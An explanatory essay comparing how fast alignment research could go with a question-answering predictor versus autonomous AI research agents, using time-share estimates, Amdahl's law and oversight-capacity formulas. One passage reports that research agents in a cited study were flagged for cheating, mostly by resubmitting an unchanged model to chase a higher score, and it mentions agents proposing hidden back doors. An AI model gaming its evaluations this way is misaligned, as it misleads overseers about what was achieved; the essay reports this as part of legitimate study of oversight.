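# How fast alignment research could go with question-answering predictors and with autonomous AI research agents

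## What are a question-answering predictor and an autonomous research agent, and how is research speed measured?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and to find out whether they do. In a typical project, researchers train a model in a new way, or probe an existing one, and measure how it behaves. AI systems can now write code, run experiments and answer technical questions, so they can take over part of this work.

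In the bootstrapping plan, present AI systems do the alignment research that more capable systems will need. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes and then criticises a typical version. Developers build agents that can write code, run experiments and attack a model to find its faults, and confirm that these agents are not covertly pursuing goals of their own. The agents and human researchers then gather evidence about the next generation of agents. If the evidence is good enough, that generation joins the workforce and helps to study its successor. People hand over more of the research with each generation, and eventually the main responsibility for it. The hope is that each generation will differ little enough from the last for the research to remain feasible.

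That plan relies on AI systems that act. A rival proposal would have the AI only answer questions and leave the acting to people. This could make research slower, since people work slowly and need sleep. How much slower depends on what each kind of system does.

### The predictor

A predictor is an AI that takes a statement or question and returns a probability or answer, without taking any actions of its own. The most developed design is LawZero's Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, philanthropists provided $40 million when the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio started the Montreal organisation in June 2025. Scientist AI's core component, the Predictor, takes a statement in ordinary language and outputs the probability that it is true. For example, the Predictor might output 0.05 for "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", according to LawZero's *The Case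 for Scientist AI*.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines a query to the predictor as a pair $(x, y)$, where $y$ is the statement and $x$ is the context to take as given. The output $Q(y \mid x)$ approximates a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability an ideal reasoner would give to $y$ after updating some prior beliefs on the training data. If $x$ describes an experiment and $y$ a possible result, the output is an outcome forecast, a prediction of the result before anyone runs the experiment.

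An ordinary language model also outputs probabilities, but for which words come next in a text. LawZero wants its Predictor to estimate the probability that a statement is true, so it sorts the training data into facts (measurements, proofs, the output of executed code) and records of what somebody claimed. A disputed claim that some training method works would enter the data as the fact that certain people made the claim, and the Predictor would have to estimate the probability that they were right. This would be valuable in a research tool because many published claims fail. But Bengio and colleagues give only requirements for the sorting step, not a finished algorithm, and LawZero is still building the system, so nobody can yet measure how fast a research team works with it.

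A probability alone also doesn't show a researcher why an answer is likely, so the design includes an Explainer, a second model that proposes statements relevant to the query. It is the part of the system that comes closest to supplying ideas. The Predictor assesses the Explainer's statements and averages over them to reach its answer, and the system can show them to the user along with the probability. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mathematical conjecture, where a good proof sketch can justify far more confidence than a direct guess.

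The earlier paper that introduced the Scientist AI, by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposes three uses for it:

- a tool to help human scientists "dramatically accelerate scientific progress";
- a guardrail that checks the actions other AI systems propose;
- a research tool for building still smarter AI more safely.

Bengio and colleagues describe a cycle for using the system in science. The system holds several competing theories of the data, each with a probability, and suggests experiments whose outcomes would best distinguish between them. For example, a test is worth running if one theory of why a model flatters its users predicts a score of 50% and another predicts 80%, but not if both predict the same score. Humans then run or simulate the experiments, and the new data change the probabilities. They do not quantify "dramatically"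 when they describe this cycle. Their main argument for using the system to design safer AI is trust, since an untrustworthy agent might propose code with back doors that nobody can find. Trust also affects speed, because people have to check work they cannot rely on.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed "oracle" AIs, which only answer questions. Early work of this kind looked for ways to contain a superintelligence that already existed, whereas LawZero hopes to train a system that never develops preferences. Also in 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool AI", which would work out options, display them and leave the choice to its user.

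### The research agent

A research agent is a language model with access to a computer, and it plans and carries out research steps itself. It works in a loop: it reads earlier results, proposes something to try, writes and runs the code, reads the score and tries again. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Anthropic's Claude look for training methods that fix a given fault. Each pass through the loop starts a fresh session and includes about 30 minutes of training on a single GPU. A file of notes carries over what the agent has already tried.

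The agents are autonomous only inside the loop. Chen and colleagues chose the faults, picked and validated the tests, and set the rules on what data the agents could use.

### One project under both designs

The research loop is the repeated cycle of choosing a question, designing a test, building it, running it, analysing the result and choosing again. For example, in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues tested whether a change in training reduces sycophancy, the tendency of a language model "to flatter and affirm a user's beliefs" (*Don't Blame The Preferences*, 2026). People did that work without a question-answering predictor or an autonomous research agent, but the project can still illustrate which steps each would help with.

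**Choosing a question.** Irpan and colleagues observed that a model often answers correctly when asked plainly but changes its answer when the user hints at a wrong one. They proposed training the model to give the same answer with the hint as it gives without it. A person using a predictor comes up with this idea, perhaps with the Explainer's help. They can then submit it to the predictor alongside competing ideas, as a claim such as "this method will cut sycophancy on this model by at least ten points", and pursue the most promising. Once somebody has named sycophancy as the target, an agent reads the literature and picks a method itself.

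**Designing a test.** The researchers took multiple-choice questions and added a user's preference for a wrong option, as in "I like answer A, but what do you think?" They trained on questions from three datasets and tested on a fourth, MMLU, a broad exam. They also used unmodified MMLU questions to check that the model had not become less capable. A person with a predictor makes all these choices, and can ask the predictor whether a model that passes the test would still give in to the user in a longer conversation. An agent can design tests too, although in Chen and colleagues' setup people had fixed them in advance.

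Somebody has to write code that collects the model's answers to the plain questions, pairs them with the hinted versions and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. A predictor can give the probability that a script leaks test questions into the training data, but a person has to write the script and fix it. An agent can write and fix the script itself.

To run their experiments, Irpan and colleagues trained four open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using several methods and a range of learning rates for each. The GPUs take equally long whoever starts the job, but an agent can shorten the gaps between runs. If a run crashes at midnight, an agent can restart it within minutes, whereas a person would not restart it until morning.

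**Analysing the result.** Consistency training reduced sycophancy without lowering exam scores. Training on an older model's answers did worse in almost every comparison. Training on pairs of better and worse answers was extremely effective on the smallest model but did worst on Gemini. To interpret this pattern with a predictor, a person proposes explanations and asks the predictor how probable each one is. An agent writes its own interpretation, which a person has to check before relying on it.

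The researchers used their results to choose what to try next, and repeated this cycle several times. In one quick preliminary test, they overwrote a small model's internal activations on the hinted prompt with those from the plain prompt. The model then resisted the hint 86% of the time, up from 49%. That result supported a second training method, which acts on the activations directly. Their first attempt made the model's behaviour diverge, so they restricted the training to the text that both prompts share. An autonomous agent makes this kind of repair by itself, while a person with a predictor decides on each repair and can ask the predictor beforehand whether it will work.

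Some larger choices at this last step change what the researcher works on. *Don't Blame The Preferences* traced sycophancy through the training of three open models and found it typically well established before preference training, the stage at which human ratings shape a model's answers. That finding might lead a researcher to stop repairing finished models and work on their training data instead. An agent instructed to raise a score on one fixed model has no reason to make that change, however many passes it completes.

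This account assumes that a person poses every query to the predictor and runs every experiment. The case for a large speed gap depends heavily on this strict assumption. LawZero's own design is looser, since it includes a scaffold, which is ordinary program code that can call the Predictor repeatedly, with a guardrail on what it releases. The 2025 research cycle also meets only half of the assumption, because humans run the experiments but a trained model generates the candidates.

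### Measuring research speed

Throughput is the number of sound research results per unit of calendar time. One way to break it down is

$$T = \frac{n\,p}{C}$$

where $n$ is the number of research loops running side by side, $C$ is the cycle time (the calendar time that one pass takes) and $p$ is the share of passes that end in a result both sound and new. An agent mainly raises $n$ and shortens $C$. A predictor mainly raises $p$, by steering people away from experiments that would have taught them little.

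Counts of experiments leave out $p$, which can be small. Chen and colleagues' agents produced 1,601 methods. Of the methods for sycophancy, 98% relied on the same basic technique, so a hundred of them amount to far fewer than a hundred separate findings. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 for cheating, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score. Each such rerun raises the count of experiments without adding any knowledge. Chen and colleagues also point out that the best of roughly 150 noisy scores will usually overstate how good the method is.

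Papers are no better as a unit of research speed. The agent wrote a short paper for each of the 1,601 methods before training began. For code, the closest evidence is about the complexity of the methods. Complexity and scores both rose over the course of each run, but among methods from the same stage of a run, the link weakened or even reversed.

Soundness is the hard part to measure. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts agree on the answer, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. For example, checking whether consistency training raised a score on hinted exam questions is crisp, but judging whether those questions capture the flattery that people worry about is fuzzy. A mistake in that judgment could undermine conclusions drawn from a hundred correct measurements. They argue that faster output brings more errors in total and pressures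 reviewers to hurry. It can also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because ten papers that share one doubtful assumption support a conclusion much less than ten independent ones would. On fuzzy questions, any figure for throughput is therefore an estimate, and a jump in output is little evidence of faster research until somebody has checked a sample of it.

Which approach ranks higher can also depend on whether we measure calendar time, labour hours or cost. As an invented example, suppose a team has ten candidate training changes. A predictor is good enough to rule out eight, and a person spends 16 hours building and running the other two. An agent without such forecasts builds and runs all ten, one after another on the same hardware, and a person spends two hours checking the results. The agent requires less labour, but could take longer and cost more because it runs five times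 as many experiments.

| | Labour | Machine time | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hour runs, person with predictor | 16 hours | 1 hour | 2 working days |
| Half-hour runs, agent | 2 hours | 5 hours | under a day |
| Week-long runs, person with predictor | 16 hours | 2 weeks | a little over 2 weeks |
| Week-long runs, agent | 2 hours | 10 weeks | about 10 weeks |

The agent always saves labour. It saves calendar time only when runs are short, or when there is enough hardware to run all ten at once, and then the team pays for ten runs where two would have done. (An agent with equally good forecasts would skip the same eight, of course.)

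For small experiments, machine time costs little compared with wages. Chen and colleagues estimate that one of their agents uses roughly $4 an hour in model use, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours the setup allows would cost about $960, excluding GPUs, which is the cost of 6.4 hours of one researcher's time. At those prices, an agent can waste most of its experiments and still be cheaper than a researcher, as long as checking its results doesn't use up the hours it saved.

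## Where does the time in alignment research go?

An agent's main advantage is in execution (building, debugging, running and monitoring experiments). If execution takes up most of a researcher's week, an agent could free most of that week. It would free much less if researchers spend most of their time on insight (choosing problems, devising approaches and interpreting results), and a predictor that improves those judgments could then matter more.

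Execution seems to take more hours than insight, but the evidence is weak, and most of it is about AI research in general rather than alignment research.

### What researchers told Epoch AI in 2024

For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers from companies, non-profits and universities how they work and which parts of their work AI might take over. The research group Epoch AI published the interviews in August 2024, before agents could run experiments reliably. The researchers' tasks fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Designing experiments included most of the engineering, such as writing prototype code, building datasets and debugging.

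Six of the eight stressed the importance of planning and forming hypotheses, but their descriptions suggested that this work goes quickly. All eight said that engineering and debugging matter and can take a very long time. Engineering remained a core part of the job even for senior people who had taken on planning and management. The full report, Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), describes high-level planning as "relatively little dedicated time, but crucial for project productivity".

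Owen also concluded from the interviews that AI agents capable of two test tasks might automate half of researchers' current work hours. In the first task, an agent has to replace one component of a language model with one that needs less compute, retrain the model and measure its performance. In the second, it has to find a timing fault in code that runs on a GPU. Owen showed participants the tasks and asked what would change if AI could do such work without help. One participant, who had spent at least a month on variants of the first task, answered that 60% of their time "would be automated". Another estimated that debugging takes up about 70% of their coding time, if it includes everything after the code first fails. A third expected to save only "hours or days in a multi-month project".

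This is a rough guess. Nobody timed their work, and people may well overestimate the share of time they spent on a long, unpleasant task. The answers ranged from a few hours to 60%, so eight other people could easily have produced a different summary. Two of the eight also objected that their work depends on more open-ended problems, and that an agent able to pass only these tests would be of little use to them. Owen points out that planning overlaps with reading and with designing experiments, so it isn't clear which hours to count as planning.

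Still, the emphasis on engineering fits a common complaint among machine-learning researchers that experience doesn't free them from fixing small faults. A beginner loses days to installing GPU software, while a senior researcher may instead lose days to a deadlock between the machines training a large model, or to a numerical error that ruins a run halfway through. Researchers use tools in ways nobody has tried, so something keeps breaking. On this view, experienced researchers finish bigger projects faster but still spend most of their time on repairs.

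Repairs are also the work a predictor helps with least. For each one, a person guesses the cause, changes a line, runs the code again and reads the error. Even if a predictor has ranked the suspected causes, the person may have to repeat these steps dozens of times in a day.

Six of the eight participants doubted that AI would soon manage tasks like the two in the tests. By September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. So the way researchers spend their week has changed since the interviews, at least in some companies. The interviews are still a reasonable guide to research with only a predictor, because researchers would have to write and debug code much as they did in 2024.

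### Attempts to measure the hours

A better estimate would need an agreed list of tasks and a record of how long people spend on each. Epoch AI has since drafted a list in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides the work of a frontier AI company's researchers into six phases and more than sixty tasks. The table below illustrates each phase with the sycophancy project of Irpan and colleagues. The last column is an addition to Epoch AI's scheme.

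| Phase | What it covers | Example from the sycophancy project | Insight or execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Working on sycophancy rather than some other fault | Insight |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Training a model to give the same answer with and without a hint | Mostly insight |
| Build | Code and datasets | Adding hints to exam questions, writing the training script | Execution |
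| Run | Training runs, evaluation runs, hardware | Training five models at a range of learning rates | Execution |
| Analyse | Results of experiments, behaviour of models | Explaining why one method did worst on Gemini | Some of each |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, decisions | Writing the paper | Neither |

Epoch AI's staff compiled the list from earlier literature and their own brainstorming. They split a task in two whenever AI might automate its parts at very different times, and they gave more detail on tasks that seem to need "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe. They rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). At 3, AI does large chunks of the work while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request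 while a person supervises. They call these ratings quite subjective.

The list doesn't include the share of time researchers spend on each task. Counting the automated tasks can't substitute for those shares, because a task that takes ten minutes a month would count as much as one that fills every afternoon. The list also includes work that most alignment researchers never do, such as keeping a product running for customers. OpenAI has sorted the text its coding agents produce by these six phases, but that doesn't show how people spend their time.

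Nobody appears to have published measurements of how research time divides among the six phases, or a time-use survey of alignment researchers. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked how they divide their working time, but it published the results without analysing those answers (METR, 2026). The answers might have been of limited use anyway. When METR checked the survey for signs of careless responses, by far the most common was a logically impossible division of working time. The sample also mixed academics, PhD students, software engineers, researchers, founders and managers, and METR did not report on alignment researchers separately.

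*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that watches a researcher's screen and uses AI to classify what the researcher is doing. Its categories include writing code, designing experiments and reading papers, as well as newer activities such as directing AI assistants, reviewing their output and debugging their behaviour. The newer categories matter for comparing agents with predictors, because an agent that saves ten hours of coding but adds six hours of review saves only four hours overall. Somebody still has to build the software and persuade researchers to accept it. It would also miss a researcher working out an idea on a walk, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, so it would probably undercount the time spent developing ideas.

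### Three kinds of alignment work

Even a good measurement for AI research as a whole could be misleading for alignment research, because some alignment work involves hardly any experiments. Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes three kinds of work in *Three types of automated alignment work* because he thinks automating each takes different abilities and has different effects.

**Empirical alignment research** means designing and running experiments with a given idea of what the researchers are aiming for, such as testing whether consistency training lowers a sycophancy score. Cotton-Barratt considers this the most obvious fit for present AI, because it needs nearly the same abilities as research that makes AI more capable, and companies are already automating that research.

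**Conceptual alignment research** is theoretical or judgement-based work on what to aim for, how to achieve it and how to measure it, and little of it resembles a training run. For example, a researcher might ask what separates harmful flattery from ordinary politeness, or whether a model that behaves well in every test could still behave badly once it has more power.

**Direct alignment work** makes a particular AI system more aligned, such as by auditing the next model's training data or monitoring the model while it trains. Cotton-Barratt compares it to engineering, and compares empirical research to science.

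Cotton-Barratt classes benchmark design as conceptual research, even though the people who run alignment experiments now usually design the benchmarks too. He agrees that the two activities are tightly intertwined, but separates them because of how they could be automated. Once a benchmark exists, an agent can try a method, read the score and try again. No such score exists for the benchmark itself, so someone has to judge whether a high score would mean what people want it to mean. Theoretical research has the same problem. AI could therefore plausibly automate the rest of empirical research while people still design the benchmarks. Cotton-Barratt adds that benchmark design is often the hardest part of empirical work, so an estimate that leaves it out often covers only the easier part.

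Of these three kinds of work, agents should have the largest advantage over predictors in empirical research with a fixed benchmark, where execution takes many hours and an agent needs little guidance. Conceptual research has few experiments for an agent to take over, so the agent's advantage there is limited to what it can contribute by thinking and writing.

The speed of direct work depends on how people use the predictor. Suppose a team wants to check 100,000 training examples for text that rewards flattery. A person who submits one example a minute by hand gets through 480 in an eight-hour day and needs about 208 working days to finish. A simple program can remove that delay by submitting the examples automatically, without an autonomous agent.

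Cotton-Barratt doesn't estimate how researchers' hours divide between the three kinds of research. Without that estimate, we couldn't work out how fast the whole field could go, even if we knew exactly how fast empirical research could go.

### Is insight the real bottleneck?

Some researchers think that hours are the wrong thing to look at, because alignment research is short of good ideas rather than labour. The LessWrong post *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* takes this view but still predicts large gains from agents. Its author had believed that speeding up safety research tenfold would require dangerously capable AI, but changed their mind after noticing how much thought people waste on getting evidence about their ideas, in tasks that a moderately capable agent could do.

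The author's team worked on parameter decomposition, which tries to split a trained network's weights into simpler parts. They spent most of their time repeatedly training small "toy" models under many combinations of settings, studying the resulting figures to guess what was going wrong, and then either trying more settings or changing the training method. Testing every combination of four settings with three values each takes $3^4 = 81$ runs for one training method and 1,620 for twenty. The team couldn't just search for the best combination, because they wanted to know how each setting affected the others. Running every combination at once would have meant a long wait and more output than they could read.

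The author proposed having many agents each go through the cycle a few times, while people review a selection of the results and choose directions. People would still do most of the work of inventing better training methods, which the author thought too difficult for the models of the time. Even so, the author estimated that six to twelve months of tooling improvements, with no improvement in the underlying AI, could make the research three to five times as fast as it had been a year earlier.

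Two months later the author cut this estimate to between one and a half and two times. The team had kept the same research agenda but moved from toy models to real ones. Runs that had taken less than an hour now took more than three, and the results were harder to interpret. The team had to think harder about which variants were worth trying, and agents could help less with that. This suggests that the split between execution and insight can change a lot within one project, and that a predictor becomes more useful as runs get longer, since each bad choice then wastes more time. Both figures are one person's estimates, and the author says the first relied too heavily on a few months of unusually suitable work. One researcher replied that people do spend a ridiculous amount of time on trivial tasks, but that handing those tasks to agents isn't easy.

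The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a stronger argument in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He compares people who want AI to solve alignment to the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them in green ink. The expert can't help, however skilled, because the client doesn't understand what they are asking for. Wentworth thinks people who hand over alignment research would be in the same position. They might misread a correct answer or accept a wrong one that looks right. They might also never notice the mistake, in which case trying again wouldn't help.

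In an example from Wentworth, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of a plan. The model produces text that would plausibly follow such a question. A colleague inspects the model's internals and finds no sign that it is trying to deceive anyone, so their boss concludes that the answer is trustworthy. But the answer could still be false even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone.

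LawZero designed its Predictor to avoid this error, but avoiding it would solve only part of the problem Wentworth describes. Someone who doesn't know which statements to ask about will get accurate probabilities for the wrong statements. With an agent, the same person will set the wrong goal, and the agent will run many experiments in pursuit of it. Wentworth proposes that the people in charge learn more about alignment themselves. He expects even partial understanding to help, so his argument doesn't imply that outsourcing is useless until someone has solved the whole problem.

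A review published under Wentworth's post replies that checking an idea is easier than coming up with it. A researcher who could never have invented consistency training can read a description of it and see why it might work. So if AI produces a mix of good and bad ideas, people can pick out some of the good ones. The review adds that people would still need to be cautious and spend a lot of time reflecting on each proposal.

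The strength of this reply depends on how much easier checking is. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* warns that the advantage might be small, citing a long debate about whether AI progress would be gradual or sudden. Both sides made reasonable points, and in 2021 many readers still couldn't tell who was right. Experienced safety researchers also often disagree about which of two research proposals is better. Checking is much easier when an experiment can settle the question, but conceptual questions often can't be settled that way.

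Another reply is that AI could make up for its weak judgement by running many experiments. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents built on Claude, called automated alignment researchers (AARs), searched for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The methods they found beat those that two human researchers had tuned by hand. Anthropic suggests that cheap experiments might let agents "brute force" their way to findings that would otherwise take an excellent sense of which ideas are promising.

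Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose one in five of a good researcher's ideas succeeds, and only one in fifty of an agent's. The researcher has time to test five ideas and the agent tests a hundred. The probability that at least one idea succeeds is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\% \quad \text{for the researcher,} \qquad 1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\% \quad \text{for the agent.}$$

The agent does better despite much worse judgement, but this assumes that the test identifies the successes perfectly. Suppose the test passes every good idea but also 5% of the bad ones. On average, the researcher ends up with 1 good idea and 0.2 bad ones, so 83% of the ideas that pass are good. The agent ends up with 2 good ideas and 4.9 bad ones, so only 29% are good. Someone then has to find the two good ideas among roughly seven, and needs some other way to tell them apart because all seven passed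 the test.

So running many experiments can make up for weak judgement about which ideas to try, but it makes weak tests do more harm. Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe the same experiment in more detail in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, and they expect the bottleneck to move from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations. They got better results when people gave each agent a different starting direction. They also chose a problem with a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack, and Cotton-Barratt classes creating such a score as conceptual work. Wentworth's worry therefore still applies in a narrower form, because people can let agents guess at methods but need to understand the problem well enough to recognise success.

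### Why a time share doesn't measure importance

Even if engineering takes most of the hours, it may not be what mostly holds research back. A task that takes 5% of the hours, such as choosing the test for sycophancy, can decide whether the other 95% are wasted. Cotton-Barratt describes a worse case, in which developers are better at designing good training than at measuring its results. Optimising for the best available measure could then leave a system less aligned than if they had followed their own judgement.

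Time saved can overstate progress for a related reason. In a METR survey, the median estimate of how much AI sped up people's tasks was 3x, while the median estimates of how much it raised the value of their work were between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the wording. METR expected a gap like this because people use AI for extra tasks that they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, though the project hardly needed one. The survey answers are self-reports, and in an earlier METR study people overestimated the time AI saved them by 40 percentage points on average. The answers do at least show that respondents saw a difference between speed and value.

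Dividing research time into execution and insight also makes them look more separate than they are. Researchers often get ideas by reading a model's odd outputs or finding out why a run failed. Owen mentions that researchers may need to know an implementation in detail, which could limit how much they can delegate. A researcher who hands all the debugging to an agent saves time but may miss an observation that would have led to the next project. With a predictor, the researcher still spends time debugging but keeps that source of ideas.

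A small share of the hours can matter as much as a large one. Suppose a project takes 400 hours, including 20 that the researchers spend choosing the question and the test. If one project in four rests on a good choice, the team spends 1,600 hours for each useful result. A predictor that helped them choose well half the time would cut that to 800 hours, even if each project still took 400. An agent that didn't improve their choices would have to take over 200 of the other 380 hours in each project to match that. This is half of the whole project, the same share of work hours that Owen thought agents might automate.

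## How much faster can research go if only part of the work is sped up?

An AI system that takes over half of a project can at most double its speed, because people still have to do the other half. Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument in 1967. The formula is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

where $f$ is the share of the original time that one part of the work takes, $s$ is how many times faster that part becomes, and $S$ is how many times faster the whole project becomes. In the denominator, $1-f$ stands for the work that takes as long as ever, and $f/s$ for what remains of the rest. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the same formula to science in general, where much of the time goes on things like collecting samples from the ocean floor.

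### Speeding up insight or execution

Nobody has measured how the time in alignment research divides between execution and insight, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 70 spent on execution and 30 on insight.

A predictor that makes insight ten times faster cuts the 30 hours spent on it to 3. The researcher still spends 70 hours on execution, so the project takes 73 hours and goes about 1.4 times as fast. An agent that makes execution ten times faster cuts those 70 hours to 7, so the project takes 37 hours and goes about 2.7 times as fast. But people have to instruct the agent and check its work. If that takes 10 hours, a tenth of the original project time, the total rises to 47 hours and the project goes only about 2.1 times as fast.

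With the shares reversed, the predictor comes out ahead:

| | Insight 10x faster | Execution 10x faster | Execution 10x faster, plus 10 hours of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 hours execution, 30 insight | 1.4x | 2.7x | 2.1x |
| 30 hours execution, 70 insight | 2.7x | 1.4x | 1.2x |

If the agent needs no supervision, it saves more time than the predictor when execution takes more than half of the 100 hours. Execution has to take at least 56 hours if the agent needs 10 hours of supervision.

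Better AI doesn't remove these limits. In the original project, a predictor that made insight instantaneous would still leave 70 hours of work, for a speed-up of 1.43. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, gives a more extreme example in which reviewing the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project, so doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. Agents reach a similar limit later. Making execution ten times faster saves 63 hours, but a further tenfold increase saves only 6.3 more. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a similar pattern in AI development. In what they call a growth spurt, progress speeds up while AI improves one component of the technology, then stalls when a component that AI can't improve becomes the bottleneck.

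A team that used both tools would finish the project in 10 hours, or 20 with supervision. The predictor saves 27 hours with or without an agent, which is a modest saving on a 100-hour project but makes a 37-hour project almost four times as fast. *O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, reaches a related conclusion about jobs in which the quality of every task affects the value of the whole. Automating one task changes the benefit of automating the others, so the tasks should not be assessed separately.

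These figures assume that a predictor helps only with insight, but it can also help with debugging. Suppose debugging takes 40 of the 70 execution hours. If the predictor halves that, the project takes 53 hours and goes 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the agent's 2.1. If it saves only a quarter of the debugging time, the speed-up is 1.6. The smaller saving seems more realistic, because a person still has to make each change and run the code again.

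On the other hand, it is optimistic to assume that a predictor makes insight ten times faster. The predictor might assess an idea in a second, but somebody still has to come up with the idea and understand what the answer implies. If insight becomes only twice as fast and debugging takes a quarter less time, the project takes 75 hours, which is 1.3 times as fast as before.

Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed amount of work, so it leaves out the execution hours a team saves when it skips an experiment because of a good forecast.

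### The limit on human attention

When a researcher runs several experiments at once, the length of their working day becomes a limit. If each pass through the research loop takes 20 minutes of their time to read the last result, question the predictor and start the next run, an eight-hour day allows at most 24 passes, however fast the AI answers. Even 24 is optimistic, because 20 minutes leaves little time to write or fix code.

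An agent that completes a pass every 30 minutes without help makes 48 passes in 24 hours. Five agents make 240, ten times as many as the person with the predictor. If somebody has to review one pass in ten, the five agents need 24 reviews a day. At 20 minutes each, those reviews fill an eight-hour workday, leaving no time to review a sixth agent's work.

The general formula is

$$N = \frac{H}{r\,m}$$

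where $N$ is the number of passes a day that one person can oversee, $H$ is the minutes they have available, $r$ is the share of passes that need their attention and $m$ is the minutes each of those takes. The person with the predictor has $r = 1$, so $N = 480/20 = 24$. With the agents, $r = 0.1$ and $N = 240$. If every pass by an agent needed a 20-minute review, the limit would fall back to 24, and the agents would have no advantage in numbers.

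Reviewing less often may also make each review slower, since the reviewer has ten passes to catch up on. If a review takes an hour, the reviewer can cover at most 80 passes aday, and two agents produce more than that.

Reviewing one pass in ten may be too little. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed humans to review 29.6% of its work and the other 39.2%. At 20 minutes a review, a person could handle at most about 81 passes a day at the first rate and 61 at the second. Research agents may need more or less review than these systems did, but the comparison suggests that accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much review a system needs.

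Robotics researchers have studied this problem for people who control several robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define a robot's neglect time as how long it keeps working acceptably without attention, and its interaction effort as roughly how much time a person spends on it before leaving it alone again. The number of robots one person can handle, called fan-out, is

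$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{interaction effort} + \text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction effort}}$$

In the invented example, an agent works alone for ten passes, or 300 minutes, and then needs 20 minutes of a person's attention, so fan-out is $320/20 = 16$. Sixteen agents that work only during office hours make the same 240 passes a day as five that work around the clock. For a person who uses a predictor and runs half-hour experiments, fan-out is $50/20 = 2.5$, so they can keep two or three experiments going at once.

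Olsen and Goodrich warn that the formula is incomplete. Interaction effort rises with the number of robots, because the person has to remember what each one is doing. They add that reprogramming a robot is also interaction, and can take far more of a person's time than the robot's independence saves. For a research agent, this would include the days people spend building tests and setting rules before it starts. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, propose a model that they found more accurate than those based on neglect time, so the figure of 16 is only a rough guide.

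Extra robots are also useless if there are only two targets to reach. Similarly, Epoch AI notes that a second copy of a paper adds no value, so adding researchers helps only if they can work on different useful tasks and then combine the results.

Agents can also lose time waiting. Suppose an agent has to stop after every ten passes until somebody approves its work. If the last approval comes at five in the afternoon, the agent finishes its next ten passes at ten in the evening and then waits eleven hours for the person to return at nine, which is enough time for 22 more passes. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) modelled several agents that take their questions to the same person. Each agent can ask a question, search old records for the answer, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. They showed that an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking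 earlier, because the answer may arrive while it is still busy. In simulated cases, their method for coordinating the questions reduced the total penalty for delays, searches and interruptions by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules. Good scheduling could therefore recover some of the lost time, although the model assumes that the person always answers correctly.

### What happens when people change how they work

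The calculations so far are based on people keeping the same mix of work, but people tend to do more of whatever has become easier. A researcher who would have spent a day working out which of two training methods is better may build both if an agent writes the code. A predictor instead leads researchers to run fewer experiments, because asking for ten forecasts is easier than running ten experiments.

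The gain depends on how well one kind of work can replace the other. If every experiment needs a fixed amount of thought before and after it, extra experiments are worthless unless somebody thinks about them, and Amdahl's law applies. In the project with 70 hours of execution, an agent that speeds up execution tenfold cuts execution's share of the time from 70% to 19% (7 hours of 37), so the researcher spends most of the week on insight. Engineers at Anthropic report a similar shift, toward higher-level work managing AI systems.

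If the proportions are flexible, extra experiments can partly make up for less thought. A common way to model this is the Cobb-Douglas function,

$$Y = E^{0.7}\, I^{0.3}$$

where $Y$ is research output, $E$ is the amount of execution and $I$ is the amount of insight. The exponents match the invented time shares, because someone who wants the most output under this function spends 70% of their time on execution, however productive each hour is. Making execution ten times faster multiplies output by $10^{0.7} \approx 5.0$. Making insight ten times faster multiplies it by $10^{0.3} \approx 2.0$. With fixed proportions, the corresponding figures were 2.7 and 1.4. Flexible proportions help both designs, but they help the agent more and so widen the gap.

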